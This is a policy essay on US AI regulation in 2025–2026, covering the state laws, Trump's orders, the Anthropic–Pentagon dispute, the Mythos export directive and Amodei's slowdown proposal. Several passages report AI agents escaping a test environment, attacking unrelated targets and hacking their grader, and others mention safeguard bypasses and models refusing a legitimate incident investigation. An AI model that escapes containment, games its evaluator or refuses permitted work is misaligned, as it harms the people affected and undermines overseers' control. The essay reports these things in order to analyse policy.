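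Supporters of SB 53 said little about China. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, writing that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing while Washington tried to agree on one. Its main argument was about a race among American companies, which might cut back on safety and disclosure to keep up with each other unless the law held them all to the same standard. When he signed the bill, Newsom said that California could protect the public while its AI industry kept growing.

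OpenAI invoked the contest with China in an August letter to Newsom. It asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had testing agreements with CAISI or had signed Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It compared the moment to the Space Race, which it argued would have been much harder to win if state-by-state rules had hampered California's aerospace companies. Asking several governments to accept the same safety work is reasonable, and SB 53 does let the state accept federal incident reporting in place of its own. But the Space Race comparison suggested a much heavier burden than the final law imposed.

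New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June. The original version would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Opponents often cited competition with China. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it a "stupid" bill that would hurt the country while its adversaries raced ahead, and an industry-funded campaign group made the same argument when it targeted the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

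Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law by removing the ban on risky releases and lowering the fines. She presented the result as a common standard for two leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. The industry's complaints probably helped weaken the bill, but the effect of talk about adversaries is hard to separate from that of ordinary lobbying or the wish to match California. At the end of 2025 only two states had safety laws written specifically for frontier developers, and New York had copied most of its law from California's, so the two didn't look much like the 50 conflicting regimes Altman had described.

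The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, was much stronger than either state law. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would test models for signs that they could escape human control, deceive their operators or help an adversary build weapons. After a year, it would propose a permanent system of federal oversight. Beall had asked for something similar in June.

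When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the evaluation bill, they talked mainly about the public's right to know the risks and about companies that rushed unsafe products to market. The danger from adversaries was one item on a list that also included lost jobs and damage to civil liberties. Hawley could easily have presented the bill as a way to beat China, since in January he had introduced a separate bill to cut American AI off from China almost completely, including a ban on importing Chinese AI technology. Both senators had strong views on China, but they evidently thought the case for testing could stand without that argument.

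### Trump's order against state laws

Trump still wanted to block state AI laws after the Senate refused to do so in July. On November 18 he called for one federal standard, warning that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race", and suggested that Congress put it in the annual defense bill. Republican leaders tried and failed to find enough votes. On December 11 he signed an executive order instead.

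Its first premise was the argument from the lead. The country was in a race with adversaries, he wrote, and to win it American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". His more detailed complaints didn't depend on the race. He objected to the cost of 50 different sets of rules, especially for start-ups. He claimed that some states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into their models, citing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. He also said that some state laws reached beyond the state's borders.

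At the signing, Trump said that Chinese companies have the advantage of a single place to go for government approval. This is nearly the opposite of Thierer's advice not to copy China. Chinese companies have one place to go because China is a centralized one-party state. The power of American states to make their own laws is part of the system that the democratic-versus-authoritarian framing is meant to defend. A single national rule can still be good policy, and democracies often adopt one, but they normally do it by passing a law.

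The order gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the state laws it considered onerous, and was to deny those states some of the remaining broadband money.
- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
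- The FCC was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers.

None of these steps cancels a state law by itself, because each depends on a court or on a power that Congress has already granted. The Task Force could argue that state laws burden commerce between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though it affected farmers across the country. A free speech challenge to forced disclosure looks more promising, since a federal appeals court in 2024 blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on their content policies. SB 53's reports on weapons risks and safety tests are more factual,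 so they would probably be easier to defend.

The threat to funding has a similar weakness. Congress decides how federal money is spent, and states could argue that it never attached conditions about AI to the broadband program. Congress gave the FCC authority over communications, which does not obviously extend to the safety of AI models, and a policy statement from the FTC doesn't bind the courts. Even so, the order could have an effect without a victory in court, because a small state that needs broadband money might drop a bill rather than spend years on a lawsuit.

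Trump also told his advisers to write a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, which led to a federal preemption draft in 2026. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, most data center matters and the states' own use of AI. The child safety exemption addressed one of the objections that had helped defeat the moratorium. He did not exempt laws like SB 53, which deal most directly with frontier models.

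## January to August 2026: security concerns bring federal review

In December 2025 Trump was trying to stop the states from regulating AI. Six months later he signed an order that invited the government to test new models before release, and ten days after that his Commerce Department made Anthropic take its two most capable models offline. Officials cited security as the reason for both steps. Anthropic had spent the winter arguing with the Pentagon over which uses of AI a democracy should allow itself.

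### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that applied the argument from values to democratic governments themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wanted democracies to use AI for national defense in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda aimed at them. He thought the same tools were legitimate against autocracies, and he wanted intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He was less certain about swarms of autonomous weapons, which have real defensive uses, but he worried that a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

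Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude already ran on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept use of their models "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic would not agree without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in early March, which ended military use of Claude and barred defense contractors from using it in government work.

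Anthropic challenged the blacklist in court. According to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), federal judge Rita Lin blocked it on March 26, finding that the department lacked the legal authority for it. In April an appeals court let the Pentagon go ahead while the litigation continued, and in May another panel heard arguments about a separate designation.

Each side could claim to be defending democracy. The Pentagon could argue that it answers to an elected president, and that Congress and the courts decide what it may lawfully do, so a supplier that adds its own limits puts a private company's judgment above theirs. Anthropic's reply depends on gaps in the law. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei pointed out that the government can buy data Americans have shared with private companies and analyze it in bulk. A capable model could infer intimate details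 of people's lives from such data, and "any lawful purpose" would cover that.

This is a good reason for Congress to close the gap, as Amodei asked. It is a weaker reason for one company to hold a veto indefinitely, and he accepted that AI companies need checks on their power too. Either way, the administration's response is hard to defend. Procurement law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a product, but officials applied the label to an American company that had disagreed with them over contract terms.

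### Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and declined to release it to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws well enough that the company feared hackers would use it against critical infrastructure. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the US government and to a small group of technology companies and financial institutions, whose software much of the internet depends on, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. With the model's help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China.

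Officials in Washington reacted quickly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the big banks to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

Until then, people who wanted the government to test models had mostly been warning about future dangers. Amodei had told senators in 2023 that dangerous systems might be two or three years away, and in 2025 the companies were still describing "concerning improvements". Now a leading developer had given up sales because it thought its own product was too dangerous. Mythos also gave the security argument a practical form. Early access to the model helps its users and leaves those who get it late in danger, so a government has an obvious interest in learning about it early and getting it to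 banks and power companies before criminals have something similar.

Mythos could also support the argument that American companies should move quickly to keep their lead over China. Anthropic wrote that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. It quoted a Chinese security analyst who complained that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

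The administration improvised its first response. According to press reports, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) described this as ad hoc licensing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but officials had not scrutinized OpenAI's trusted-access program as closely. The administration opposed licensing, yet it was now deciding, without a written rule, who could use one company's product.

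Officials also disagreed about who should be in charge. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, already tested models under voluntary agreements and wanted to stay in charge. The intelligence agencies wanted to take over, and Bessent's Treasury was running much of the response to Mythos. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses to approve medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

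### The order Trump did not sign

After weeks of negotiation among the agencies, the White House sent companies a draft executive order on May 19, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Asked about risky new models at a press briefing that day, Vance said that the president wanted to win the AI race against every other country, and that the administration was "trying to balance that safety against innovation". That week Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters publicly urged the president to go further and require government approval of powerful models before release.

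On May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated they supported the plan. Both already shared models with CAISI, so a formal program would have changed less for them than for a company that did not.

Three opponents of the order spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, before the ceremony, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026): Mark Zuckerberg of Meta; Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models; and David Sacks. Musk disputed this, writing on X that he spoke to Trump only after the decision and had not known what was in the order. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had sat in on briefings about the order that week and had reportedly said he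 would not oppose it.

Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down and give China an edge, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory, according to Politico reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Only the second point depends on China. The fear that a voluntary program will turn into a licensing requirement would be just as strong if no other country were building AI.

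The White House called off the ceremony on Thursday, May 21, about three hours before it was due to start. Some guests were already flying to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

The argument that America must protect its lead over China had never before stopped a federal safety measure so directly. Newsom never mentioned China when he vetoed SB 1047, but Trump gave the lead as his reason within hours, though it may not have been his only one. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", and Politico reported that some chief executives had planned to send deputies, which would have spoiled the photograph. Others in the industry wondered why the Treasury would lead a cybersecurity program, or whether sharing a model with Washington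 for 90 days would stop a company from sharing it with allied governments that run their own tests. Even if the China argument was partly a cover for these motives, Trump evidently thought it was the explanation the public would accept.

### What changed by June 2

Trump signed the order on June 2, without a ceremony. Apart from minor wording changes, it differs in two places from the draft Politico published on May 22.

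| | Draft of May | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government's early access to a model** | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| **Commerce Department's role** | Other agencies consult the head of its standards laboratory | They consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the laboratory |
| **Participation by developers** | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **Which models count** | The NSA director decides, using classified tests of hacking ability | Same |
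| **Who gets a model early** | Developers and officials choose "trusted partners" together | Same |
| **Licensing** | A clause says the section does not authorize it | Same clause |
| **If tests show that a model is dangerous** | No provision | No provision |

The argument for keeping America's lead over China therefore shortened the maximum length of an optional review by 60 days. Some people in the industry had wanted to cut the window to 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vance, called the order a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle of delaying the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

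The comparison probably understates the argument's effect, because it covers only the last two weeks of a longer negotiation. The draft already contained the clause against licensing, and Hassett's suggestion about drug approval shows that at least one person in the White House had supported a more demanding system a few days earlier. Whether the shorter window protected the American lead at all depends on how much a delay of that length would reduce it.

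The argument from security kept everything else. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave the agencies 60 days to design a classified way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and to set a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models cross the threshold. A developer can then do three things, all by choice:

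- ask officials whether a model it is building qualifies
- give the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets the model
- work with officials to choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix their weaknesses early

The 30 days come before release to the partners, so the public might wait somewhat longer. Most of the rest of the order concerns the government's own defenses. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share information about software flaws and fixes, and the agency that protects civilian networks was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

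Trump did not name China or any other country in either version, though he mentioned theft by "adversaries". He also covered much less than his AI Action Plan had a year earlier, because the classified tests cover only hacking, the danger that Mythos had drawn attention to, and leave out biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would not qualify.

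The White House insisted on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute thought the order imperfect but a step in the right direction. He worried more about the NSA director's discretion, which a government could "weaponize" against a company it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and nobody outside the government can comment on the threshold as they could with an ordinary regulation. Publishing a test of hacking ability could help an attacker, but keeping it classified prevents the public from checking whether officials apply it evenly.

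A week before the signing, the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the cancelled draft was about as mild as a federal measure could be, and that a voluntary program was the most that could be expected from this administration. They accepted that a 90-day wait is a real drawback. Their stronger argument was that without an orderly process the government would still intervene, but through back channels and case by case, and that a White House under pressure would overreact to a serious incident. Trump's signature on June 2 answered part of this complaint by creating a process, but his administration bypassed it ten days later.

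### The June 12 directive

By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block most of its hacking abilities, and kept Mythos 5 for selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

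The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method was narrow, exposed only minor, already known flaws, and produced nothing that other public models could not. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a great deal at stake, including a stock market listing it had filed for that month. The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders had only the company's account.

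They also had to infer the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the most likely basis as the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that governs exports of civilian technology with military uses. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly often to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to cut off every non-American from a commercial product. If the department did use this power, it is unclear how a flaw in a model's safeguards relates to weapons of mass destruction.

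The directive did not formally contradict Trump's June 2 order. The order's clause against licensing provides only that one section does not authorize it, which leaves the Commerce Department free to use a separate law. In practice, though, the government's action was much more drastic than the licensing Sacks feared, because the Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 after its release under undisclosed criteria, while a licensing agency would have examined it beforehand under published ones.

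As with the 2022 chip controls, officials used a power they already had by law. Just Security warned that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the department may have no option but to keep issuing private, one-off directives. The weakness of these directives is that they sort people by nationality, so in principle any American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital's security team could not.

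Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, found this absurd for another reason. He pointed out that the administration had approved sales of advanced chips to China and now wanted to ban Britain from using the best American models. The directive grouped Britain with China, although the democratic-versus-authoritarian framing places it on the American side. Marcus, the critic who had testified beside Altman in 2023, expected the decision to push Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home, which would help China directly.

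Commentators disagreed about the motive for the directive. Ball could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery". It was natural to suspect that Anthropic was being targeted so soon after the Pentagon dispute, especially as the company said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do everything the government had complained about. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, blamed Anthropic, writing that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release.

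The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for 18 days. On June 26 the government let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on June 26 after discussions with the administration.

On August 4, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain its AI oversight (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They accepted the need for intervention, writing that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into another company's network without instructions to do so, and that the government could not be passive. But they warned that customers who cannot predict when Washington will switch off an American model will plan around that risk, perhaps by adopting a cheap Chinese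 model. They used the argument about protecting America's lead over China to ask for a law, saying that clear rules would protect the lead better than secret discretion.

Their evidence that customers were switching was thin. They cited a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after June 12, and the company that OpenAI's models had broken into, which had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones kept refusing to help. The second example concerns overly strict safeguards rather than government secrecy. The reasoning is still plausible, because businesses avoid suppliers that might suddenly disappear.

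The senators also asked which agencies make these decisions, what standards they use, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. Trump's 60-day deadline for the classified tests and the voluntary framework passed on August 1, but three days later the senators wrote that many questions remained about how the order would work.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead and for binding tests

Anthropic supported both competing with China and regulating AI in this period. Its paper *2028*, published on May 14, explains the link between the two and describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, the United States does neither, and Chinese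 laboratories stay a few months behind or catch up. Authoritarian states then shape the rules, and cheap Chinese systems spread across the developing world.

Anthropic argued that if the two countries are nearly level, companies in both will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". A long American lead would relieve that pressure. It would also give Washington more influence in talks with Beijing about shared dangers, which Anthropic supported. Amodei had described this idea as "breathing room" in 2023, and Anthropic now specified the lead in months.

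As evidence that a Chinese lead in AI would be less safe, the paper reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. It also cites a CAISI test in which one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These differences are serious, but they show what Chinese companies do now, not what the Chinese government would require if China were ahead.

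A longer lead would not necessarily bring more safety. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead in May 2026. A week after it published the paper, Trump cancelled a voluntary review because "we're leading China". He treated review as a threat to the lead, and nothing in his reasoning suggests that he would have worried less about losing an 18-month lead. Anthropic could reply that several months is too short for anyone to relax. But a country with a lead of any length can fear losing it, and none of the paper's three recommended policies (closing loopholes in chip controls, stopping distillation, and promoting exports of American AI) would require testing in the time gained.

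Amodei supplied one in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The critical risks that Anthropic had set as a condition for mandatory tests in 2025 were now clearly here, Amodei wrote, and disclosure laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough. He compared AI models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. Under his proposal:

- developers of models above a threshold of computing power would have to submit them to a qualified outside tester
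- testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three
- the government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favoritism
- companies would have to guard their model weights and report serious incidents promptly

He justified these rules on grounds of public safety and hardly relied on China to make the case. At the end of the essay, he turned to the contest with China and proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries and coordinate safety rules. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. He suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and giving people facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's.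 This was the most developed form of the argument from values that any AI company had offered, because it would bind democratic governments as well as companies.

Critics thought the whole program served Anthropic. Sacks accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it frightened officials into writing rules that suited it. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued that exaggerated risks would lead to rules that mainly hurt developers of open models, who compete with companies like Anthropic. The Decoder added that Claude also reached the government through Palantir, a data company whose software helps immigration agents find migrants, so Anthropic's products could strengthen the kind of state power that Amodei warned about.

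The charge has some merit, because Anthropic still stood to gain from tighter chip controls and had less to lose from mandatory tests than some rivals did. But a company that cared only about revenue would have signed the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic also kept its position after June 12, when the government had just shown how a power to reverse releases could hurt the company. It repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its motives also don't determine whether its proposal is good. Amodei could answer LeCun's objection by showing how the tests would treat open models, but his essay gives little detail on that.

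### Chips and models at the Banking Committee

The day before the directive, the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing called "AI and the American Dream". In his opening remarks, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, used China to argue both for reducing major risks without hampering innovation "or pushing it overseas" and for export controls that would not give adversaries tools they could use against Americans. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing* (2026), he hoped the next chapter of responsible innovation would be written in America, not China.

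Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, concentrated on chips. She said that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had refused her invitation to testify while lobbying to sell to China. Her reasons for regulating the industry at home were electricity bills, lost jobs, and the danger that AI companies' debts could bring down banks. In the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), she mentioned China mainly as a reason to control what Nvidia could sell.

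Warren's most useful witness was David Feith, a former Trump official who had worked on technology at the National Security Council until 2025 and was now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026) described the contest as one between systems that restrain power and systems that concentrate it. He expected Huawei to produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, but cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total. He backed three bipartisan bills that Warren wanted the committee to take up, which would ban sales of advanced AI chips to China, restrict the machines that make them, and track chips to prevent smuggling.

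Feith also argued that export controls are consistent with light regulation at home, a point the administration's critics often questioned. "We would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union," he wrote, adding that free enterprise has never required selling the most sensitive technology to hostile powers.

He is right about chips. Customs officers can stop a shipment to Shenzhen without limiting what American companies buy. A model that runs over the internet is different, because the company serves Americans and foreigners from the same system. The next day, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 for Americans to deny it to everyone else. A government that wants to control who abroad can use the most powerful models may therefore end up regulating how companies release them at home, even if it favors light-touch rules.

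### The Trahan-Obernolte draft

Two days after Trump signed his order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had opposed the 2025 moratorium, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. They sought comments on the draft before introducing a bill.

The draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, a much narrower preemption than the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked nearly all state AI regulation for ten. In return, federal law would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to hire an independent organization to check that they did, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). CAISI would license those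 auditors and receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, and whistleblowers would get protection.

The audits go beyond California's SB 53, because Wiener had dropped audits from that bill. Otherwise the draft is similar to the state laws it would replace. Amodei had wanted a power to block releases, and the draft contains nothing like it. CAISI's standards for models would remain voluntary. Still, the draft contains a federal standard, which Trahan had said the 2025 moratorium lacked.

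The sponsors used the contest with China to sell the compromise to different audiences. In the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. Trahan said in the same release that the draft would let the United States set the global standard on AI. Houchin's argument is about keeping America's lead, while Trahan's assumes that a country needs rules before others can copy them. Houchin's argument also supports preemption less than it seems to, because if rules on frontier developers slow American companies, federal audits would slow them too, and preemption would save only the cost of complying with several versions.

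The draft pleased neither side completely. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised parts of it that would help "win the AI race", such as shared computing resources for researchers. The House Democrats' own commission on AI said it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. Brad Carson, president of the pro-regulation group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. His objection has more force for AI than for most industries. Mythos was two months old when the sponsors published the draft, and a state that noticed a new danger in a model's design the following year would have had to wait for Congress to act or for the three years to run out.

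## September to December 2026: the call to slow down and the new bills

In June Amodei had asked Congress to make developers submit their most powerful models to outside testers. On September 12 he called on his own industry to slow down. On September 29 six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and by early December members of Congress had proposed three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. An obvious objection to any slowdown was that American limits would not bind developers in China.

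### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons to slow down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Amodei thought this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. They did little damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He didn't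 blame OpenAI alone, saying that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He still thought the pause that about 27,000 people had requested in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the models of the time about the dangers of later ones. Those models couldn't do much on their own or deceive anyone in a serious way. Researchers have plenty to study in current models, and he believed that if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" for that work, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

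He proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises and can report incidents. Some bank supervisors already work this way.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
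- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies. In October it gave this kind of access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. The second step is harder because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need the government's support.

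*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favorably to the call, and the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to new commitments from the leaders of "Anthropic, OpenAI, and others". This was Altman's second change of direction, since he had asked senators for licensing in 2023 and called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025. He need not have been insincere. A company loses far fewer customers by slowing down along with its rivals than by slowing down alone, so an executive can oppose a rule one year and welcome a joint slowdown the next.

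### How long a lead lasts if one side slows down

Amodei did not want the United States to stop building AI. He wrote that not building the technology could put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, while a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

An agreement among American companies to slow down together protects each one's commercial position, but it protects the national lead only if Chinese companies also slow down or something else holds them back.

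If American developers are 8 months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers keep their pace, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 16 months. By then the Americans have reached the point they would otherwise have reached after 8 months, so they have gained 8 months. A milder slowdown gains the same amount of time over a longer period, and a sharper one does so over a shorter period. A leader unwilling to fall behind can therefore gain at most the length of its lead from a one-sided slowdown.

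Anthropic had estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead. That lead would probably cover only part of the year or two that Amodei wanted, so the plan also needed a longer lead, Chinese participation, or both, and he asked for both. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he urged Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. He had long said these controls would give the country "breathing room", and he now proposed using some of it to slow down.

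The calculation leaves out two things with opposite effects. If Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models, as Anthropic argues, slowing the American frontier would slow them too, and the lead would last longer. But if AI is speeding up its own development, a company that continues at full speed gains more each month than the last, and the lead would disappear sooner.

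### The charge that the plan is a gift to China

Trump posted repeatedly on Truth Social that week about winning at AI. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a commentary for the British magazine UnHerd. Trump had reasoned the same way in May, when he called off the first version of his executive order.

The charge is strongest on Amodei's own premises. If AI systems have begun to build their successors, a month of delay matters more now than it did in 2023, and a rival that catches up now might pull ahead for good. A slowdown may also be hard to end, because each new incident would be a reason to extend it. The export controls meant to hold China back have leaked, as Feith told the Senate in June. Americans would therefore accept a guaranteed delay in return for controls that might not work.

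In May, Sacks had used the same argument against voluntary reviews, a much weaker measure, and had also warned that they might become mandatory. Amodei's essay gives that warning some support, since he made a voluntary commitment and called on governments to require the same of everyone else.

These arguments apply much more to some parts of the plan than to others. Evaluators who work inside a company and read its records take up some staff time, but they don't slow a training run much. Limits on the speed of progress are a real disadvantage. The arguments also depend on the faster side ending up with something it can use. A company that races to build a swarm of agents it can't control has gained little over its competitors, and a swarm that spreads through the internet would also reach the country that built it.

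Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had a different reason for thinking that the United States could make AI safer without losing its lead. In August he and four other Democrats had argued that clear rules would keep customers from leaving American suppliers. If he is right, a company that loses a few weeks to a published test could gain buyers who would otherwise choose a Chinese model. This argument supports testing and disclosure better than it supports Amodei's second step, because even a clear speed limit can slow a company down.

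### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, doubted a premise that Amodei shared with his critics, that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. He found this claim "more asserted than demonstrated", though he agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues and that democracies need enough military, economic and technological strength to deter aggression.

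He asked which capabilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long. He also asked how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineers, minerals, alliances and logistics matter too, and how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Finally, he asked why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it does become powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant.

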